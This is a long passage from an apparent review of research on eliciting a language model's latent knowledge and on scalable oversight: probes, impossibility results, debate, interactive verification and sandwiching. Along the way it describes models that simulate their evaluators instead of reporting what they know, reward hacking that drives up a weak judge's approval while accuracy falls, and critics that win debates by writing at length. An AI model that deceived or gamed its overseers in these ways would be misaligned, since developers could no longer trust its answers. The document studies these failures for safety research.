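Labels are a problem because a reporter can learn to imitate the people who wrote them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They record a language model's activations for both versions. To remove the difference between the words themselves, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two sets of activations into probabilities, p⁺ that "Yes" is right and p⁻ that "No" is right. Training makes this loss small, on average over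 all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 and 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.2, it is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is zero both with 1 and 0 and with 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave higher accuracy in their tests, and suggested a way to choose between them without labels.

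Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for the models' tendency to favour one answer over the other. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered only part of the information in the activations.

An experiment with misleading prompts is closer to the diamond problem. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. Most of their models hardly reacted, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations apparently still carried the right answers when the output got worse.

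### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a low CCS loss is no evidence that a probe has found the truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose a probe gives

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe is perfectly consistent and confident about the letter z. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or even that a linear probe can behave this way. The probe that training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations.

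Farquhar and colleagues therefore added features that stood out. The probe's task was to tell whether a film review was positive, and they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. With activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, CCS and two other methods that use no labels fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting parameters, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

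Real reviews don't end in "Banana", so the researchers also tried a more natural test. They added to each review an opinion from a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In a subtler version, on a different task, the prompt described Alice's general views once but never gave her answer to the question. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions where those views were relevant.

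The experiments with Alice are the most directly relevant to ELK. A probe that outputs Alice's opinion works much like a human simulator, with Alice in place of the examiner. Language models learn to predict what many kinds of people would write, so their activations may represent the beliefs of scientists, novelists and the person asking the question. Those beliefs can be logically consistent too. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more sophisticated methods will also have trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

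Their results also suggest that the logic in CCS contributes little to its performance. They cite Scott Emmons's finding that a standard method, which looks for the direction in which the paired activations differ most, is 97–98% as effective. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, which is the wording, and that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

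### Models that learned to answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in cases where they knew the right answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained 96 models to give wrong answers in some contexts. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

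They trained probes only on Alice's easy questions, which stand for the cases people can label, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A question might be hard because its numbers are large or because it concerns an obscure town. They measured success by the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

(AUC of the probe − AUC of the floor) / (AUC of the ceiling − AUC of the floor)

The floor is a probe trained to reproduce Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's contexts. When questions for Alice and Bob were equally hard, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an average AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Results varied by subject, from 40% on science questions to 92% on whether a review was positive. (Two subjects gave meaningless percentages because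 the floor and ceiling were almost the same.)

Probes on middle layers did best. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead, so an examiner who chose the wrong layer might recover Bob's answer. Varying the phrasing of the questions for one model also lowered the average share recovered across methods from 63% to 41%.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Because CCS needs no labels, it should in principle benefit from hard questions too, so this result removes much of the reason for avoiding labels.

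Mallen and colleagues also tested the kind of alarm that the Alignment Research Center had proposed. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. The alarm distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUC of about 0.95. It was less accurate in subjects where the training had barely changed Bob's answers, which suggests it was responding to more than Bob's name.

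A similar result held when researchers repeated the experiment with Mamba, a language model with a quite different internal design (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*). Probes trained on Alice's easy questions reached an AUC above 0.70 on Bob's hard ones.

These experiments are good evidence that a model's activations can contain the right answer when its output is wrong, and that a probe fitted to easy cases can often find it. They are much weaker evidence that the probe is a direct translator. The researchers needed correct answers to score the probes, so even the hard questions were ones that well-informed people could answer. A probe that tracked what a well-informed person would believe could have scored just as well. The models had also learned most of what they knew before light further training taught them Bob's mistakes. When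 the researchers instead adjusted all of a model's parameters, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models after the lighter training.

A probe could still be useful without being very accurate. Mallen and colleagues point out that its mistakes only need to differ from those in the model's output and those made by human labellers, which would make it an independent check.

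### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The table of thefts is an informal argument that correct labels don't guarantee an honest reporter. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned a similar argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which represent facts about a situation, an agent's decisions and the score it receives as variables, with an arrow wherever one affects another.

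One of their examples is an agent that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. Let Y be whether the code is really correct, D the agent's answer, and E the answer that a human engineer considers most likely. The engineer can't observe Y directly in every case, so the agent's score has to depend on E. An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given what it observes:

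P(Y = D | observations) ≥ P(Y = y | observations), for every possible value y

Here P stands for the agent's own probabilities. An honest agent can therefore be wrong, like a referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call.

Now suppose that the engineer makes no mistakes on any code used in training, but would make some on code written to hide its faults. Consider two goals:

- score 1 for giving the most probable true answer, and 0 otherwise
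- score 1 for giving the engineer's answer (D = E), and 0 otherwise.

The two goals require different answers on the deceptive code but the same answers in training, so an agent that pursues either one will score perfectly in training. If the training method doesn't favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce the one that simulates the engineer. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no such method can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

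A companion theorem shows that if the engineer's training feedback contains errors that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible score is dishonest, because it has to repeat those errors. Random errors do less harm, since an agent that can't predict them may still score highest by being honest.

The theorems assume that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, that each question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. The first assumption excludes ontology mismatch, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work. This makes their setting easier than the real problem, so unfamiliar concepts can't explain the lack of a guarantee.

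The paper's title overstates its theorem, which shows that a human simulator is possible but not how likely one is. The theorem also applies only to methods that don't favor one agent over another when both perform equally well. It isn't clear that real training meets this condition, since networks tend to learn some solutions more readily than others, and probes fitted to Alice's easy questions usually did carry over to Bob's hard ones. Developers could also try to make training favor honesty, using penalties like those Christiano and colleagues considered or feedback based on the agent's activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods this way but don't offer a solution.

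### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposes describing the evaluator to the model during training. Each training example carries a label for how good or how biased the feedback is. When people later use the model, they attach a label for a better evaluator than any described in training. The hope is that the model has learned to satisfy whichever evaluator the label describes, and will draw on what it knows to satisfy an ideal one.

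In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on political articles ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labelled with its slant. They then tested it with the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its pairs of answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any training on slanted articles, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

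In the other experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. In training, it earned a reward of 1 for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing with one, and a label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility". With the label set to 0%, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, while a model trained without labels accepted 47.9%. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well. In the other three, the model kept agreeing with users much as before.

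This experiment was easier than ELK in an important way. In about half of the training cases, agreeing with a wrong answer earned a reward below 1, so rejecting it earned more. The model could learn from those cases that a low label means "be accurate". In the vault, no evaluator can reward the right answer about a perfect fake screen, because none can recognise the fake. A model might therefore learn to imitate the best evaluator it saw in training, and keep doing so when the label describes a perfect one. Harris and colleagues raise a related objection to their own method, that a model may not believe a description of an implausibly good evaluator. They present the method as an improvement to training and don't claim that it solves the problem.

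### When the world can answer

A claim about a drug or a crystal can eventually be checked against a physical result. When the phase 3 trial of rentosertib ends, patients' lung capacity will have risen or fallen, whatever any model or doctor predicted. People can misread the evidence, as the A-Lab's team did with some X-ray patterns, but another laboratory can measure the powder again. In ELK, by contrast, the only answers available for training are people's judgements, and on the questions that matter, those judgements may rest on evidence that somebody has altered.

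Examiners should therefore check whether they face ELK before they rely on a probe. In the vault, someone could walk in and test the diamond with equipment that the guarding system can't control. Nobody could do this for every plan, but a random sample would help. If one in ten approved plans conceals a theft, 30 random inspections will find at least one theft 96% of the time. The inspections would also supply correct labels for cases that people get wrong from the video. In those cases, a direct translator would do better than a simulator of the people watching.

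When the answer will take a long time to arrive, an examiner could first score any of the model's forecasts that come due early, although a good record on five-year forecasts is weaker evidence about forty-year ones. When an experiment is too dangerous, researchers can sometimes test a harmless relative of the virus, but they then have to argue that the two behave alike. A good enough fake could fool an inspector as well as the camera, and an inspection after the system has acted comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible.

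## Can weaker judges check a stronger model's claims?

Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that a judge approves. The judge may be a person or another model, and it may know less than the model it is judging. If it can't tell true claims from persuasive ones, it will end up rewarding persuasion. For example, if it approves 90% of true answers but 95% of false answers that come with a polished argument, a model that knows the truth will get more reward for a polished false answer. Scalable oversight refers to methods that weaker judges use to supervise more capable systems.

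*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a weaker judge's approval rose while the stronger model's accuracy fell. The researchers trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics and rewarded it whenever a smaller model judged its answer correct. The smaller model could solve only about two thirds of the problems. The Google model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The researchers could detect the fall because they had the right answers, which they used only to measure accuracy and not in training. Developers without the answers would have seen only the rising approval and would not have known when to stop training.

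Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a bad answer does more damage than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. AI judges seem to accept bad answers more often than they reject good ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were acceptances of a wrong answer.

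### Breaking a claim into parts

A judge who can't assess a whole claim may still be able to assess its parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, a method based on this idea. It combines answers to easier subquestions into an answer to a hard question, then uses that answer for training.

The judge has to be very accurate on each step of an argument. If an argument has 20 steps and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, it will accept only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of sound arguments. A more lenient judge would let more flawed steps through, and one flawed step can be enough to make the conclusion false. Mathematicians can avoid this tradeoff by using a proof checker, but most subjects have no similar tool.

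A model can also solve a problem with sound steps but without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a mathematical analysis problem that a model solves by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval to close in on the answer. Each step is correct, but the model does none of the analysis, so an examiner hoping to learn an insight from the model would not find one in the solution.

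Another option is to divide a question among experts. A heart specialist may not know which of five diseases a patient has but may be able to rule one out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses partial answers of this kind to estimate a model's accuracy on questions that no single expert can answer. In the simplest case, there are K options and the experts rule out one wrong option at random for each question. If they rule out the model's own answer on a share m of the questions, then

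accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) · m

With five options and m = 5%, the model is right 80% of the time. The estimate doesn't show which answers are right, and it will be inaccurate if the experts tend to rule out options that the model rarely chooses.

### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. The hope is that a debater that can find a flaw in its opponent's argument will point it out to the judge.

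Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people check a stronger model's claims in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each participant chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a control condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

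Debate apparently helped judges more than a single advocate did, but they were still not very accurate. The percentages match 53 right answers from 92 people, or 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%, so the judges may have finished no better than chance. The debate group also started at 41%, ten points below the control group, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had merely confused everyone into guessing.

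Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and another, the critic, agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Objections were also easier to check in these tasks than they would be for a claim that a drug will be safe in 40 years. A critic can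 object to a program by giving an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input.

Debate can also make training more reliable. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. When they used the correct answers as the reward, it peaked at 77.3%, so the critic closed

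(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to impose a word limit of at most 150 words, which also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped the judge.

A weak judge may find it easier to follow two models cooperating than debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. If both models make the same mistake, they won't disagree about it, so their discussion won't alert the judge to it.

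### A prover questioned by a verifier

Computer scientists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. If a false claim survives each round of questions with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most

qᵀ

If a verifier has a probability q = 0.3 of missing an error in each of T = 5 rounds, the probability that it misses the error in all five is about 0.2%. This assumes that the rounds are independent, but a verifier that doesn't know the relevant chemistry may miss the error in the fifth round for the same reason as in the first.

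Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried the arrangement with ordinary language models in *Trust but Verify*. GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test made up of expert-level academic questions, and supported each answer with three to five claims that could be checked separately. The verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The paper then compares two groups of answers: those that GPT-5.5 never changed and the verifier accepted, and all the others. The last two columns of this table follow from the paper's figures.

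| Field | Questions | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right | Right answers that the verifier accepted | Wrong answers that the verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89 | 77% | 28% | 85% | 40% |
| Biology and medicine | 147 | 50% | 33% | 57% | 39% |
| Physics | 37 | 33% | 19% | 70% | 52% |
| Chemistry | 26 | 78% | 29% | 58% | 14% |
| Engineering | 25 | 31% | 56% | 50% | 73% |
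| All, including other fields | 513 | 59% | 31% | 68% | 39% |

A judge's acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is right. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds by 68/39, or about 1.7, while the test in the example of 10,000 candidates multiplied them by 16.

Verification worked best in mathematics because the verifier recognized more of the right answers there. It accepted about 40% of the wrong answers in both mathematics and medicine. A verifier can check whether one step follows from another without knowing the answer, but it has to know the facts about a rare disease. If that difference explained the result, the verifier should also have caught more of the wrong answers in mathematics. Perhaps it could often solve the mathematics problems itself. Researchers could find out by asking the verifier to answer every question alone, which would show how much the questioning adds.

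The reversal in engineering may be due to chance. Five of the 16 accepted answers were right, compared with five of the other nine. If acceptance were unrelated to correctness, a reversal at least this large would occur about 22% of the time.

The results are more worrying for a weaker pair of models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same exam, 15% of the answers Haiku accepted were right, compared with about 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. They suggest that even without ground truth, users could tell that a verifier can't judge the claims from a vanishing gap in accuracy between accepted and other answers, but nobody can calculate that gap without the correct answers.

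A simpler method did at least as well on GPQA Diamond, an easier set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Answers that Sonnet gave eight times out of eight were right 91.5% of the time, while Sonnet's answers that Haiku accepted were right 84.2% of the time. Each method covered roughly three quarters of the questions, though the repeated sampling took more computing. Answers that passed both were right 96.3% of the time, so the methods' errors overlap only partly. Sedoc and colleagues also assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer, and they offer no protection against a prover that tries to fool the verifier.

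### Impossible statistics

Checking a model with AI judges adds little if the judges share its errors. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found a mistake that models from different companies share. They showed each model a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, then asked the model for its own estimate. One source disagreed with the rest and sometimes backed its figure with statistics that could not be right.

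In one conversation, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, but an analyst put it at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. With a sample of 2,400, the margin of error should be about

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2400) ≈ 2 percentage points

The stated margin was 0.03 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning included the remark "something seems off", but its final estimate was still around 52–55%.

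Pradhan and Goley measured how far a model followed the dissenting source with

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others)

A score of 0 means the model sided with the others, and a score of 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. A plausible description of the dissenter's method raised the score, and adding valid statistics raised it further. Adding impossible statistics instead raised it about 74% as much as adding valid ones. The pattern held across all six models, from four families.

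When Pradhan and Goley showed the models only the claim about retention and asked for a statistical review, each model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They did much worse on an impossible p-value in a marketing example. Telling the models to check the statistics during the conversation helped some of them. Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.24, while its reliance on valid ones fell by 0.05. Pradhan and Goley describe the effect of such instructions as blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh for Opus but fits several of the others. These results suggest having a judge check each piece of evidence separately before it sees the other sources' conclusions.

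A panel of judges would not have solved the problem, because every model made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured this kind of overlap on 83 items that one AI judge got confidently wrong. The median verdict of three other judges was the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Some of the reference answers may be mistaken, which would make the judges look worse than they are. If the errors are real, consulting all four judges is hardly better than consulting one.

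### Learning more than the labels contain

Developers can also accept that the judge is weak and hope that the model learns more than the judge could teach it. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model labels the training examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. If the larger model already has a good grasp of the subject, it may learn what the labels are meant to capture without copying every mistake. If it learns to reproduce the mistakes, it resembles the human simulator, except that it imitates the small model instead of a person.

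Researchers score the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is similar to the share of the gap that Mallen and colleagues calculated for their probes. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as a student trained on correct labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic report that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts, and a server returned a score for each one based on the correct labels. Someone supervising a superhuman model on unanswered questions would not have those labels. One of the agents' two selected methods carried over to both mathematics and coding, and the other only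 to mathematics. Wen and colleagues tried a third method on a production model, and it made no clear difference.

A related hope is that a model trained on questions people can answer will behave correctly on those they can't. Studies disagree about how well this works. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six collections by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each collection into ten levels of difficulty, and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, where it sometimes made a model worse than it had been without training. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little to do with how hard questions were for models. People who train a model on questions they find easy therefore can't assume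 that these are easy for the model, or judge how much harder for it the questions they can't answer will be.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can test oversight methods on questions whose answers are already known to someone. In a design called sandwiching, they choose a task at which a model is better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the model using the method being tested, without help from the experts, who score the result at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses these three roles, with a non-expert user guiding a model as it writes software requirements.

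Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts simply chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering specialised exam questions or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read. Both sets of questions came with correct answers, so the researchers did not need experts to grade the responses.

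| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The participants and the model did better together than either did alone, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that others have found that such benefits depend heavily on the task. On the exam questions where the participants' combined vote showed 99% confidence, they were right only 81% of the time. They could not have seen this without the scoring, so in real oversight they would have gone on trusting those answers.

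Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that their version was easier than the real problem. They told participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. They also excluded the best participant from each of the two groups of five, because both had outperformed the model without help.

Once no expert is better than the model, nobody can do the final scoring. Developers then have to assume that a method that worked when the model was slightly ahead of its judges will still work when it is far ahead. They can test part of this assumption by keeping the judges the same and using increasingly strong models while experts can still score the results. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four kinds of oversight game in which success declined in all four as the supervised system grew stronger. Sandwiching also treats the experts' answers as the truth,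 so if the experts share a mistake, a method that leads non-experts to the same mistake will be scored as correct.

### Working out what the judge believed

A judge's mistaken feedback may still be informative if developers know what the judge thought was happening. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Their example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Ordinary training treats this as approval of hovering there. But if developers know the person believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can count the feedback as approval of grasping.

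Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as "grasped the ball", and assume that

feedback = Σ (how strongly the person believes the feature is present) × (how much the person values it)

The sum runs over all the features. If developers know the beliefs and observe enough varied feedback, they can solve for the values. If the person always believes that two features occur together, developers can't tell from the feedback which one the person values. Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity disappears. Since nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré tentatively propose building approximate belief models from large AI models.

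This could stop a model from learning to make the hand look on camera as if it is holding the ball merely because the feedback rewarded it. But it only recovers what people want. It doesn't show whether the hand is holding the ball, and when only the model can tell, developers still have to get it to report what it knows.

### Judges compared with laboratories

Many of these precautions have counterparts in laboratory science.

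| Laboratory practice | Counterpart in oversight | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judge already believed; Sedoc and colleagues kept the verifier's private reasoning from the prover | The judge still has to read the arguments, and so is exposed to their persuasiveness |
| Controls | A single advocate instead of a debate; training without a critic | Somebody needs correct answers to compare the results |
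| Replication | More judges, or the same question asked again | The judges may share their errors |
| Prospective tests | Experts who score a sandwiching experiment only at the end | The experts already know the answers, or can work them out |

Developers could come closer to a prospective test by having judges assess a model's predictions about the coming year, then scoring the judges once the outcomes are known.

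The comparison with laboratories fails when a model is trained on a judge's approval, because the model changes towards whatever the judge approves, whereas a powder's X-ray pattern doesn't depend on which chemist measures it. The judge's error rate from before training may therefore be far too low for the answers the model gives afterwards, just as an antibiotic's record against earlier strains no longer applies once bacteria evolve resistance. Repeating the test with the same judge won't reveal this, however carefully researchers blind it. They can remeasure the judge's accuracy during training on questions with known answers, and keep another judge out of training, but this will reveal the change only if it also affects those questions.
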